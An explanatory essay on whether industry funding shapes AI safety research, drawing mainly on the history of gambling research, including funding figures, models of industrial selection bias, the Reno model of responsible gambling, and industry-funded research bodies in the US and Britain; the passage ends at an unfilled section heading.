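# Whether industry funding shapes AI safety research, judged against the history of gambling research

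## How funding can influence a field without changing any result

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. The harm ranges from everyday injury, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice to someone in distress, to a loss of human control over systems that outperform people. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do part of this research themselves and support part of the rest with money, computing credits, data or access. People disagree about whether that support shapes what researchers study and how they describe their findings.

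A funder can have a large effect on a field without buying results. The dispute over industry funding is much older in gambling research than in AI safety. Gambling companies paid for much of the research on gambling over several decades, and critics say that researchers consequently learned a lot about gamblers and little about gambling products.

### Who pays for AI safety research

Estimates of spending on AI safety depend on which research they count. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an older survey of the field's finances, covered only research on the risks of advanced AI, such as human extinction, which excludes most work on harm to ordinary users. This exclusion matters for a comparison with gambling, because a gambler's debt is more like the harm a chatbot does to a teenager than like a catastrophe caused by a runaway superintelligence.

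AI companies, philanthropists and governments are the main funders of AI safety research. Companies pay their own safety teams and make grants to outsiders. Philanthropic spending is easier to see. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a charitable funding platform, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $409 million in 2025, with about $1 billion projected for 2026. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one fund passes it to another.

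The figures for government funding are less reliable. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events posted on the forum LessWrong, lists $159 million from Britain's AI Security Institute, and its compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That conclusion is doubtful because the dataset's itemised grants from all funders total about $335 million for 2024 to mid-2026, less than Manifund attributes to Coefficient for 2025 alone.

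A single grant can also combine public and company money. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million at the AI Security Institute, pools government money with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies, and nobody has published how much each gave.

### Kinds of influence, and fraud

Industry-funded research shows outcome bias when its results or conclusions favour the funder. An example would be a slot machine maker funding studies that find its machines safer than other studies do. The best measurements of this bias come from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), which reviewed research on drugs and medical devices, found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable efficacy results.

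Agenda bias is a shift in which questions researchers study, and it can occur even when all their answers are honest. For example, a gambling company might pay for excellent research on the psychology of compulsive gamblers but none on how fast its machines spin. Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research at the University of Colorado, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) that industry-funded gambling research tends to stress the psychological and genetic traits of people with an addiction.

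Framing is how researchers describe a problem's cause, who is responsible for it, and which remedies to consider. Two researchers can frame the same finding differently. If losses climb steeply after midnight, one may write about failing self-control and recommend counselling, while the other writes about opening hours and recommends closing earlier. The Reno model, an influential account of responsible gambling, focuses on the gambler's own informed choices.

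A field can acquire any of these slants through selection by funding. A company backs researchers whose interests or methods already suit it, those researchers prosper, and the field changes even though no one in it has changed their mind.

None of this requires fraud. The US Office of Research Integrity defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion, so choosing a topic doesn't count. Outcome bias is a less clear case, because falsification includes omitting data in a way that misrepresents the research. In medicine, Cochrane reviewers found that the sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of study quality, and did better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), so those checks do not detect whatever causes the gap between sponsored and other studies.

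### How companies can affect the evidence

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can affect what the public learns about their products. One way is to withhold unwelcome findings from their own research, as Exxon did with the accurate forecasts of global warming it produced from the late 1970s. More recently, four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children in its apps and virtual-reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected the privacy of minors.

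A company can also publish only favourable results. Facebook employees reported that banning several hate organisations' accounts reduced hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no paper from the company about a failed intervention. They suspect that such failures exist and went unpublished, though no outsider could check this.

Design choices are harder to spot because the study is published in full. When Twitter tested fact-checks written by its users, its researchers measured how much engagement with a post fell after a note appeared on it. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so the effect would have looked much smaller if they had measured the post's total spread, both before and after the note.

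Companies can also fund academics whose work suits them. They can pay for sound research on another cause of the same harm, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial distraction. Coca-Cola, for example, funded extensive research on obesity and lack of exercise. Bero described an even clearer case at the National Academies workshop, in which tobacco companies funded a Center for Indoor Air Research. Its peer-reviewed projects covered topics such as carpet fumes and office plants, but never second-hand smoke. In technology, such research tends to shift attention from the product's design to its users, as when platforms supported studies of labels that discourage people from sharing falsehoods.

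Finally, companies can restrict data. X, formerly Twitter, told some academics to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Even generous sharing can skew what researchers study if the data cover only what users do. For much of the past decade, companies gave outside researchers no tools for probing the algorithms that choose what people see, so those researchers mostly studied the users. A company may also choose which researchers it works with, as critics complained Meta did for its election studies.

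The 2025 paper provides limited evidence because its examples come mostly from social media, many of them from Meta. They show that each route exists, but not how often companies use it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want academics to stop working with companies, which often hold data that nobody else has.

### Selection by funding in heart medicine

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017), a paper in the philosophy of science, gives a precise account of how a funder can bias a field solely by choosing whom to fund. It draws on a disaster in cardiology. In the late 1970s, doctors disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients lived, which took years to determine. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle judged them by whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days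 or weeks and made the drugs look good.

Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views did not change, published prolifically and sat on government advisory panels. Stopping irregular heartbeats became the usual measure of a drug's success, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs raised the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

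Because the money could have influenced these doctors unconsciously, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which funding cannot bias researchers' judgment. Twenty simulated researchers choose between withholding a drug, which succeeds 50% of the time on average, and giving it, which succeeds 45% of the time. Each runs trials of whichever option looks better, then revises that belief by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence), using their own results and those of their contacts. Their methods differ, so each researcher's success rate for each option is drawn from a normal distribution around that option's average. A researcher with a lenient measure of success may honestly find that the drug succeeds more than half the time.

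From time to time in the model, a researcher leaves and a newcomer copies the methods of one of those who remain. Each researcher's chance of being copied equals their share of all the trials. A researcher who runs 75 of 1,500 trials has a 5% chance, and an extra 100 trials would raise that to about 11%. The company's only action is to pay for extra trials by any researcher whose method favors the drug by more than a set margin.

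Company funding lowered the proportion of researchers who settled on the better option, and more funding lowered it further. This happened only when researchers used different methods, productive researchers gained influence, and the company could choose whom to pay. When everyone used the same method, the money had no effect because the company had no methods to choose between. Public grants deepened the bias when an agency funded the most productive researchers, because it rewarded those whom the company had already made productive. They reduced the bias when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

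Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real company knows in advance how a scientist's experiments will turn out. They rebuilt the model with 100 scientists and a funder that learns whom to back by trial and error. To their surprise, the effect survived, though it weakened when a second funder gave money at random. They assumed that the company could afford to fund every scientist at once, which is a generous assumption even for the drug industry. The two models make it credible that selective funding can bias a field of honest scientists, but they don't measure how large the effect is in any actual field.

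These models also don't fully represent agenda bias. The simulated researchers all study the same question using different methods, so those the company selects report friendlier results, and a comparison by funder would show the difference. If researchers differ in topic instead, that difference can disappear.

### An invented field of twenty teams

Suppose a field has twenty research teams of equal size, ten studying gamblers and ten studying gambling machines. A company funds only the teams that study gamblers. Those teams grow by 20% a year, while the teams that study machines shrink by 10%. After n years, research on gamblers is equivalent to 10 × 1.2ⁿ of the original teams, and research on machines to 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

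| Year | Research on gamblers | Research on machines | Gamblers' share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 57% |
| 3 | 17.3 | 7.3 | 70% |
| 5 | 24.9 | 5.9 | 81% |

Nobody has altered a finding or even changed subject. Suppose an auditor looks for bias by comparing funded and unfunded results. There is nothing to compare, because the funded and unfunded teams study different questions. If a few unfunded teams also studied gamblers, their results would match those of the funded teams, because everyone is honest and equally competent. The risk ratio, which was 1.27 in medicine, would be 1. Checking the studies one at a time would not reveal the funding's influence either, since each study is sound. Yet a legislator who wants to reduce gambling harm would find about four times as much research on gamblers as on machines.

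### What evidence of agenda bias needs

A count of topics would show the same 81% share however much the company contributed to it. To measure the company's effect, one has to know what the teams would have studied without its money. If both halves of the field would otherwise have grown at the same pace, the company raised the share by 31 percentage points. If government grants would have made the gambler teams grow just as fast, and the machine teams would have shrunk anyway, the company had no effect on the share.

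Nobody can observe what would have happened without the funding, so an investigator needs a comparison, such as the same scientists before and after a grant, applicants who narrowly missed one, or a country where somebody else funded the research. Internal company documents can also help, since they may record why a funder preferred one project to another.

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in research on how misinformation is shared and sparse in research on platform dynamics. Research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks showed no clear tilt. Agenda bias would produce this pattern, but they say they cannot tell whether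 the ties changed scientists' priorities or whether companies chose scientists whose priorities already suited them. Their data also do not show what anyone would have studied without the companies.

Research may focus on gamblers rather than machines for reasons other than company money. Psychologists are trained to study people, so they will probably study gamblers whoever pays. Questionnaires are also cheap, while a machine's inner settings may be a trade secret. This second reason is not wholly separate from industry influence, because the company decides what to keep secret. Governments have their own priorities too, and ESWI's *How governments influence public health research*, a summary of a literature review, warns that their involvement can also endanger the integrity of research.

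AI safety research does not simply follow grants. *A genealogy of AI safety* found about 37 times as many papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, as the topic's roughly $1 million in recorded grants would predict. This is weaker evidence about company influence in general, because grant records leave out the salaries that AI companies pay their own interpretability researchers.

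Asking researchers whether money influenced them settles little. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* (2021) reports that earlier studies disagreed about whether ties to industry skew academic agendas, and that survey respondents may be unaware of outside influences on their choices. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* (2018) collects the opinions of alcohol researchers, one of whom complained that industry funds only certain kinds of questions, but the reviewers caution that these opinions are not measurements.

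Comparing industry-funded work with independent work also depends on knowing who took the money, which published papers often don't disclose. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 conference papers from 2015 to 2019. Between 15% and 20% of the purely academic papers acknowledged a company, but only three of all the papers searched had an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. In the social media sample, 49% of papers had ties to industry, but only 20% disclosed any. Relying on the papers alone would put more than half of the company-linked work in the independent group, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

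## The Reno model and the responsible gambler

*A science-based framework for responsible gambling* (2004), a position paper by Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer, introduced the best-known framing in gambling research, the Reno model. Blaszczynski and Ladouceur were psychologists in Sydney and Quebec, and Shaffer helped lead an addiction research group at a Harvard teaching affiliate. The model set out principles for gambling companies, health services, community groups, governments and gamblers. The paper defined responsible gambling as policies and practices that prevent and reduce the potential harms of gambling. That definition could cover anything from a warning poster to a ban on fast machines, so the model's assumptions matter more than its definition.

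Hancock and Smith (2017), in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)*, traced the model through four papers and listed its assumptions, which include these:

- The final decision to gamble rests with the individual.
- To decide well, the individual must know how the games work and what playing them may lead to.
- Gambling harms a small number of players, and programmes should mainly target them and others at high risk.
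- Companies, governments, researchers and other interested parties have similar goals and should work together.

They say the model also assumes that the social benefits of legal gambling exceed its costs and that companies must not knowingly exploit vulnerable people.

The three researchers and a colleague, Lia Nower, wrote the next paper for the Australian Gaming Council, the country's main gambling industry body. The council published it in 2005, and an academic journal published it in 2008. Its central idea was informed choice. When gamblers spent more than they intended, the four researchers attributed it to "a series of poor decision-making and/or ill-informed choices".

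In the third paper, *Responsible Gambling* (2011), Blaszczynski, Collins and colleagues reported the consensus of researchers who had met in Boston two years earlier. They divided duties among governments, companies and individuals, but wrote that, once informed, "gamblers assume the burden of gambling responsibly". In the fourth paper, Peter Collins and others (2015) sorted attitudes to gambling into prohibitionist, libertarian and restrictivist, and argued that policy should be based on evidence rather than moral conviction.

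### Informing the gambler or changing the machine

If harm comes from ill-informed choices, the obvious remedy is product disclosure. A company publishes the odds and the average payout, explains that a run of losses does not make a win more likely, warns about excessive gambling and lists places to get help. The gambler can then weigh the likely cost against the pleasure and stop at an affordable amount. This works only if people notice the information, understand it and can still act on it mid-session. Some psychologists doubt the last condition. Hancock and Smith cite an argument that consent means little once machine players enter "the zone", a state in which they have lost control over their gambling.

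An accurate figure can also mislead. Hancock and Smith recount that the government of Alberta, Canada, reported a 92% payout from its gambling machines while keeping about 30% of the money wagered. Both figures could be right if 92% is the return on each bet and 30% is a share of the cash that players put in. Someone who inserts $100 and bets it all once can expect to have $92 left, but few people bet only once. If the player keeps betting whatever remains, the expected balance after n rounds is 100 × 0.92ⁿ dollars, or about $72 after four rounds and $66 after five.

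Product measures change the machine itself. A player's average loss per hour is the size of each bet, times the number of bets per hour, times the share of each bet that the machine keeps. Suppose a machine keeps 8% and someone bets every three seconds, or 1,200 times an hour. At A$10 a bet, the expected loss is A$960 an hour. A A$1 bet limit cuts that to A$96, and also halving the machine's speed cuts it to A$48. Telling the player about the 8% reduces the loss only if the player then bets less.

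In 2010 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government, proposed measures of this kind. According to Hancock and Smith, they included a A$1 limit per button press, a A$150 cap on hourly losses, and systems that let players commit in advance to limits on time and money. The commission also wanted independent regulators and an independent national research institute. Hancock and Smith report that governments did not implement these proposals, and that the commission had already dropped an earlier proposal, compensation for harm, under industry pressure.

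Product measures also have drawbacks. A bet limit restricts people who gamble without trouble, and Blaszczynski and colleagues want governments to weigh responsible gambling measures against civil liberties. *Extending the RENO Model* (Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues, 2015) warns that players who must set a loss limit may choose a very high one and then play up to it. This is a good objection to limits that players choose, but it does not apply to a fixed cap.

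### The critique and the reply

Hancock and Smith argue that the Reno papers gave governments and companies a scientific justification for weak regulation. Companies wanted profits and governments wanted tax revenue, and both could point to leaflets and helplines as proof that they were acting. The papers repeatedly called for more research, but mostly on how to screen gamblers, correct their mistaken beliefs and treat them. Hancock and Smith accept that gamblers bear responsibility for their actions, but they object that dangerous products and business practices get too little attention in the model.

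The model's originators, Shaffer, Ladouceur and Blaszczynski, reject this reading. Responding to a similar critique in *The Lancet*, they wrote in *Gambling Control and Public Health* (2020) that the model assigns responsibility to many parties. Under the model, governments have the final responsibility for consumer protection laws, and companies must minimise harm and give people the information they need. They also separate making a decision from being responsible for its results, and ask who decides to gamble if the individual does not. They call information necessary but not sufficient for an informed choice.

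The 2011 paper partly supports them. Blaszczynski and colleagues recommended banning near-misses, which are losing results that look almost like wins, and stop buttons, which give players a false sense of control. They also recommended that gambling machines offer ways to limit losses and that venues remove cash machines from the gambling floor. Hancock and Smith list bans on near-misses and cash machines among the measures that the model's supporters avoid, which is unfair to the 2011 paper. However, its recommendations on game features don't include a maximum bet or slower machines, although both directly reduce how fast people can lose money.

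The paper's advice on evaluation also focuses mostly on the gambler. Blaszczynski and colleagues ask evaluators to measure at least one of knowledge, reported skills and attitudes. They say changes in behaviour and reductions in harm are important too, but a leaflet could meet the minimum standard just by teaching people the odds.

Critics also point to what governments and companies did with the model. Hancock and Smith found that official websites covered public education, counselling, schemes for gamblers to ban themselves from venues, and codes of conduct with staff training, but did not mention high-risk products. Delfabbro and King agree in *Blame It on Reno* that most attempts to reduce harm from the riskier products tried to change individual behaviour rather than the products or the industry's practices. The research was less one-sided than the policy, since Australian researchers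 studied jackpots, free spins and banknote slots in those years. Hancock and Smith's rejoinder, *Replacing the Reno Model with a Robust Public Health Approach*, proposed a legal duty of care for gambling operators.

Part of the dispute is about the burden of proof. Blaszczynski and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that there was no evidence-based consensus that responsible gambling measures prevent harm, and called for better evaluations. Waiting for proof, however, favours products already on the market. Hancock and Smith reply that regulators should act before the evidence is complete when a product appears dangerous.

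The two sides also disagree about how many people gambling harms. Shaffer, Ladouceur and Blaszczynski put gambling disorder at about 0.6% of the population, and say that the rate has stayed steady in the United States since the 1970s despite a great expansion of gambling. They add that most people with the disorder had other mental health problems first. *Gamblers' perceptions of responsibility for gambling harm* (Marko, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) cites research from Victoria, Australia, in which 70% of the harms that gamblers reported fell on people outside the high-risk group. Both figures can be true, because many people lose more than they can afford without having a disorder. However, a count of harms does not show how serious each one was. The product could also be at fault even if it harmed few people, just as faulty brakes are at fault even though they injure only a few drivers.

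Neither side has changed its position. Livingstone (2023) titled an essay *The End of 'Responsible Gambling'*. The publication list of the Division on Addiction, Shaffer's research group, includes a 2024 paper by the three original authors whose title describes the "science-based glass" as half full.

### Whether money produced the framing

Industry support for the model is well documented. Hancock and Smith write that it grew out of roundtables supported by governments and gambling companies. The Australian Gaming Council published the 2005 paper and hosted events where its authors presented it to researchers, regulators and policymakers. In 2015, Shaffer and colleagues thanked five lottery operators and an Australian clubs' organisation for supporting their project. The 2020 reply discloses funding from many gambling businesses, including DraftKings and the slot machine maker Aristocrat,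 and declares no conflict of interest.

None of this establishes that the money came before the idea of responsible gambling, which is older than the Reno model. The researchers who proposed the model trace the idea to industry. According to Blaszczynski and colleagues, the term came from companies' voluntary codes of conduct. Shaffer and colleagues add that responsible gambling programmes imitated "responsible drinking", which the brewer Anheuser-Busch had promoted since 1982, and that they arose partly to "deflect government oversight". The researchers therefore gave a scientific form to an idea that companies already used, rather than inventing it for their sponsors.

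The authors may have had their own reasons for finding the idea convincing. Ladouceur was publishing research on how gamblers think as early as 1984. But Shaffer had co-written a public health account of gambling in 1999, five years before the Reno paper. Hancock and Smith report that Shaffer's group received about $7 million from the industry between 1996 and 2009. Both papers date from those years, so comparing them can't show whether the money changed his emphasis.

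Governments and the wider culture also favoured individual responsibility. Sweden's state-owned gambling operator based its programme entirely on gamblers' responsibility for their own behaviour. The sociologist Gerda Reith observed in *Reflections on Responsibility* (2008) that talk of responsibility had spread through Western nations along with gambling. She was writing four years after the first Reno paper, however, so we cannot tell from her observation whether that talk or the Reno model came first.

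In *The Gambling Establishment and the Exercise of Power*, Orford (2017) offers an explanation that doesn't require a conspiracy. Powerful groups can decide which questions get onto the agenda, and their position is even more secure when everyone, including academics, accepts their way of describing the subject. Orford's example is a research programme on high-stakes machines in British betting shops, which an industry-funded charity commissioned and a panel chaired by a Reno author oversaw. By Orford's account, the researchers studied problem players rather than problem products. At a conference on the results, a senior figure from the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, and the head of a large bookmaker both concluded that "we should be looking at people not the product".

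Industry money does sometimes pay for research on products. Bacta, the trade association for Britain's arcade and pub machines, funded a study by Collins and others on the effects of making betting shops lower the maximum bet on their machines. It compared limits of £50 and £10. Hancock and Smith object that campaigners wanted £2, and suspect that Bacta was interested in £10 because it hoped to raise the limit on its own members' machines to that level. They offer no proof of this motive, but the case shows how a funded study can address the product and still leave out the option reformers most want tested.

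The documents are more consistent with companies choosing whom to fund than with companies buying conclusions. The companies supported and publicised researchers whose framing already suited them. Sponsors may also have influenced what particular papers emphasised. Drafts and letters from the roundtables could show whether they did, but the published papers cannot.

### "When the Fun Stops, Stop"

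British bookmakers used the idea of the responsible gambler in their advertising. In 2014 William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power founded the Senet Group, which called itself an independent body for raising standards. The next year it launched the slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop", which appeared in shop windows, in betting advertisements and on footballers' sleeves. By the group's own count, about 40% of British gambling companies were displaying its messages in 2018. Gambling companies paid for all of the group's work, so the money and the framing plainly had the same source.

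*When the Fun Stops, Stop* (van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues, 2021) examined how the group described gambling harm in its websites, advertisements, interviews and submissions to government. It found a repeated contrast between the millions who gamble for fun and a vulnerable few who lose control. The group's chair told BBC Radio Sheffield about meeting people who had lost their homes and concluding that nothing the industry did had caused this. The chair said some people were simply "much more vulnerable to gambling". The study could not determine why the group chose this framing.

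Between 2015 and 2017 the group paid a market research company to survey adults, about 2,000 at a time, on whether they recognised the campaign and whether it had prompted them to gamble more responsibly. The group used the answers to claim that it had helped more than a third of regular gamblers control their gambling, although nobody had measured how much they bet. In 2018 the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising, rejected a claim that the campaign reduced harm.

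Van Schalkwyk and colleagues summarise two experiments that measured betting. In one, the message had little or no effect on how much football fans who had bet on sports online went on to bet. The other used larger samples, higher stakes and more realistic tasks, and found either no benefit or a harmful effect. Where it found harm, people who saw the yellow version of the message bet a larger share of their money than people who saw no message. The message's design may have been partly to blame, because "fun" appeared in larger letters than "stop", even after the group adjusted the sizes in 2015. Both experiments measured bets made soon after people saw the slogan, so they provide little evidence about its effect over years.

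They are also weak evidence against product disclosure, because the slogan discloses almost nothing, not even the odds or the expected cost. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues found nothing in the campaign about depression, suicide or homelessness, or about which products are riskier than others. A notice stating how much a typical player loses on a machine in an hour would need a separate test.

The Betting and Gaming Council, an industry body, took over the campaign in 2020 and has also used the slogan "Take time to think". In *The impact of responsible gambling framing on people with lived experience*, Marko, Thomas and colleagues (2023) see no evidence that such "safer gambling" messages differ meaningfully from older ones, because both are about what the individual should do.

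### How people harmed by gambling understand responsibility

In a 2022 survey, Marko and colleagues asked 363 regular gamblers in Australia what causes gambling harm and what could prevent it. They left the word "responsibility" out of their questions to avoid suggesting an answer. Most of the gamblers still explained harm as a failure of personal responsibility, and many used phrases familiar from company and government campaigns, such as "know when to stop" and "set limits". The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the campaigns gave people these views.

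The two camps draw opposite conclusions from this kind of result. In another Australian survey, most people who had suffered some gambling harm held themselves responsible for it. Shaffer, Ladouceur and Blaszczynski cite this finding as support for treating the individual as the main agent of recovery. Orford thinks people with little power tend to blame themselves because the larger causes are hard for them to see. Researchers could test these interpretations by comparing places with different campaigns, or by questioning the same people before and after a campaign begins.

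For the 2023 study, Marko and colleagues interviewed 15 people whose own gambling had harmed them and six women harmed by a relative's gambling. Most of the gamblers had tried to do what the messages advise. They set limits on one betting account and then opened another elsewhere. One woman had signed up to have venues turn her away, but was able to walk into one several times. When she complained, staff told her staying out was still her responsibility.

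Many of the gamblers blamed themselves and felt ashamed, and some hid their gambling for fear of what others would think. One man said the shame had kept him lying while the problem grew. The secrecy also hurt their families. All six relatives had been lied to, and several had lent money or taken over someone's finances. The study is small, and the researchers found some participants through support and advocacy groups, whose members may be more critical of the industry than most gamblers. It shows how responsibility messages can add to shame, but not how often they do.

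Few of those interviewed wanted to prohibit gambling. Many asked for more and franker information, like the smoking warnings that show what the product can do to a person. Some also wanted governments to restrict gambling advertising and set mandatory deposit limits.

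## Who paid for gambling research, and on what terms

Gambling companies paid for much of the research on gambling in the United States, Britain and Australia, mostly voluntarily. They often gave the money to an intermediary, which collects industry money and passes it to researchers. The intermediary is supposed to prevent companies from deciding who gets a grant or what a study concludes. How well this works depends on who runs the intermediary and who chooses the topics.

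### The American casinos' research fund

The American Gaming Association, the trade body for US commercial casinos, set up the National Center for Responsible Gaming (NCRG) in 1996. Boyd Gaming, a casino company, paid the start-up costs, and casinos and their suppliers pledged $4.5 million. Casino executives did not want to repeat the tobacco industry's mistake of hiding the problem, according to the trade-press article *Responsible Gaming Leaders* (Green, 2014). By 2006 the NCRG had raised more than $15 million, and it described itself as the association's "affiliated charity" (NCRG, 2006). It is now the International Center for Responsible Gaming (ICRG). Global Gaming Expo, a casino trade show, puts total commitments at nearly $40 million on its web page *International Center for Responsible Gaming*.

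The bylaws of the National Center for Responsible Gaming (NCRG) reserved at least half the seats on its board for people from outside the industry. NCRG's *Annual Report 2000* lists 22 directors, ten of whom worked for casino companies or the trade association. The others included the chief of a Choctaw tribe that had donated to the center, and Howard Shaffer of Harvard, who later co-wrote the Reno model of responsible gambling. In the same year, while Shaffer was on the board, the center gave his division at Harvard Medical School a $2.6 million contract to set up a research institute.

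The board set policy and raised money, while outside scientists reviewed the grant applications. From 2000 the Harvard institute also ran a grant competition for researchers elsewhere. The center's first grant paid for a Harvard estimate of how common gambling disorders were in the United States and Canada. The National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, ranked that estimate among the best available.

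But the center's mission was already limited to "pathological and youth gambling". One of its first neuroscience grants paid for a trial of the drug naltrexone, and in 2000 it awarded more than $500,000 for research on the neurobiology of pathological gambling. A proposal to study the speed of slot machines would have fit that mission less easily. Casino money may not fully explain this emphasis, because federal addiction research had a similar one. The director of the government's National Institute on Drug Abuse gave the keynote speech at the center's first conference, speaking about addiction as a brain disease. The center also publicised the public health account of gambling that Shaffer had written with another of its directors.

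The International Center still chooses topics in advance. Its *Request for Applications for Research on Responsible Gaming* (2025) offered up to $437,500 for one new research centre. Reviewers would score applications using a procedure modelled on the US National Institutes of Health's, and a board of independent scientists would make the final choice. But the topic was how to get more gamblers to use responsible gambling tools, such as spending limits and play breaks. The suggested projects included achievement badges, social norms and default settings. Default settings are a feature of the product, so the topic extended beyond the gambler, but none of the suggestions involved changing the game itself.

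Donors can also choose research topics. Bally's, a casino company, gave $600,000 for research on young adult gamblers and responsible gambling tools, according to GGB News' *Bally’s Donates $600K to ICRG*. esports.gg's *MGM Resorts and BetMGM commit $1 million to responsible gaming initiatives* describes a $450,000 gift for research on sports betting and player behaviour. MGM's chief compliance officer has also joined the International Center's governing board, according to Focus Gaming News' *International Center for Responsible Gaming names new board members*.

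The center does sometimes seek research on what sellers do. Research Connect's *ICRG Research on the Effects of Advertising and Messaging in Lottery Gambling* lists a 2025 call for studies of advertising and promotions, though the call concerned lotteries rather than the casinos that founded the center. Independent scientists can keep a donor from choosing who wins a competition, but they can choose only among the proposals the call attracts.

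### Britain's Responsible Gambling Trust

Britain briefly tried a stricter separation, in which different bodies raised the money, distributed it and set the research agenda. That system failed, and from 2012 the Responsible Gambling Trust, later renamed GambleAware, both raised and distributed the money. An advisory board helped set the research strategy, which the Gambling Commission, the regulator, endorsed. *Fair Game* (Cassidy, Loussouarn and Pisac, 2013), a study of gambling research from Goldsmiths, University of London, describes how this worked. The Trust relied on voluntary donations from gambling companies and planned to spend £5.3 million in the year to March 2014, of which 10%, about £530,000, was for research. A single gambling grant from the Medical Research Council, a public funder, could be three times as large as that research budget.

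Neil Goulden chaired the Trust and the Association of British Bookmakers at the same time, after a career at the bookmakers Ladbrokes and Gala Coral. In 2013 he wrote that there was "very clear evidence that problem gambling is about the individual", not any particular product. At the time, the Trust was preparing the research on betting-shop machines that Orford later criticised. Steve Donoghue, a gambling consultant, pointed out that Goulden would have to present the findings for the Trust and then respond to them for the bookmakers.

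The Trust's chief executive, Marc Etches, who had led a campaign for a casino in Blackpool, said the industry was "kept at arm's length" from research. The claim had some basis, because the advisory board and the regulator both had a formal say in the strategy. But the Trust's chair had publicly answered the programme's main question before the results came in.

Of the 27 people who discussed the Trust with Cassidy and colleagues, 18 seriously doubted its independence. Eleven researchers said they would not apply to it for money. Their reasons included conflicts of interest, damage to their reputations, and grants too small to support a worthwhile project. Such refusals can produce selection by funding even if the funder never rejects a critic, because researchers who distrust it do not apply.

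The Trust had more influence than its research budget suggests. In *Industry interests in gambling research*, Cowlishaw and Thomas (2018) expressed concern that an industry-funded body was the main commissioner of British gambling research on the government's behalf. GREO, a Canadian research organisation, concludes in *Systems of funding for gambling research* that voluntary contributions bring more industry influence than compulsory ones. Britain has since introduced a compulsory levy.

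### What researchers and companies said in "Fair Game"

Cassidy and colleagues interviewed 109 people, including researchers, regulators, policymakers, treatment providers and gambling executives, in Europe, North America, Australia, Hong Kong and Macau. They concluded that money tended to go to "safe" questions, mostly about problem gamblers, while more serious questions went unanswered or were never asked. In their view, safe research satisfies the public's expectation that somebody is studying gambling, without disturbing the relationship between governments and companies. One academic in Hong Kong or Macau said it was relatively easy to ask problem gamblers how they felt, and thought this helped to explain why so few articles examined how casinos operate.

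They also found that companies regarded voluntary contributions as gifts rather than as a cost of doing business, and so still felt that they owned the research. Cassidy had some experience of this from a project with Loussouarn, which received £90,697 between 2006 and 2009 from a joint programme of the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder, and the Responsibility in Gambling Trust, the Responsible Gambling Trust's forerunner. The research council administered the whole grant, which should have kept the industry-funded trust from having any part in running the project. Near the end, the trust nevertheless asked Cassidy to submit press releases for its approval. The request concerned publicity rather than findings, and Cassidy declined it.

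The three researchers disclosed this history in their report. They had also attended free events that the industry supported, but had taken no direct payment from it for research or speaking. The European Research Council paid for "Fair Game".

Researchers found data harder to get than money. Companies refused or ignored most requests, and they alone decided what was commercially sensitive. Interviewees described having to "seduce" an operator by producing work that was uncritical or commercially useful. Companies often asked academics who did research for them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Researchers who got access often did so through a chance meeting or a long acquaintance, so others could not repeat their work. Control of data gives companies a stronger hold over research than grants do, because researchers can look for other funders but cannot get a company's records elsewhere.

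Some interviewees blamed governments as well. Canadian provinces run legal gambling themselves, and gambling taxes supplied an average of 10% of state and territory tax revenue in Australia. A European policymaker said that reliable research on which products are most addictive could change the law across the European Union, but that nobody wanted it because of the taxes. In Macau, academics at public universities could enter casinos only on certain holidays or with special permission.

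The interviews cannot show how many data requests companies refused or which studies researchers abandoned. That would take a log of requests, or rejected proposals to compare with successful ones. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk. Cassidy and colleagues chose which remarks to print, and wrote that they wanted to "disrupt existing relationships" between the people who produce research and those who use it. To protect their sources, they removed all identifying details from some quotations, so readers cannot tell whether those remarks came from an academic, an official or an executive. Some interviewees refused industry money and criticised those who took it, while a few said it had not affected their objectivity.

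### Player data and the Sydney centre

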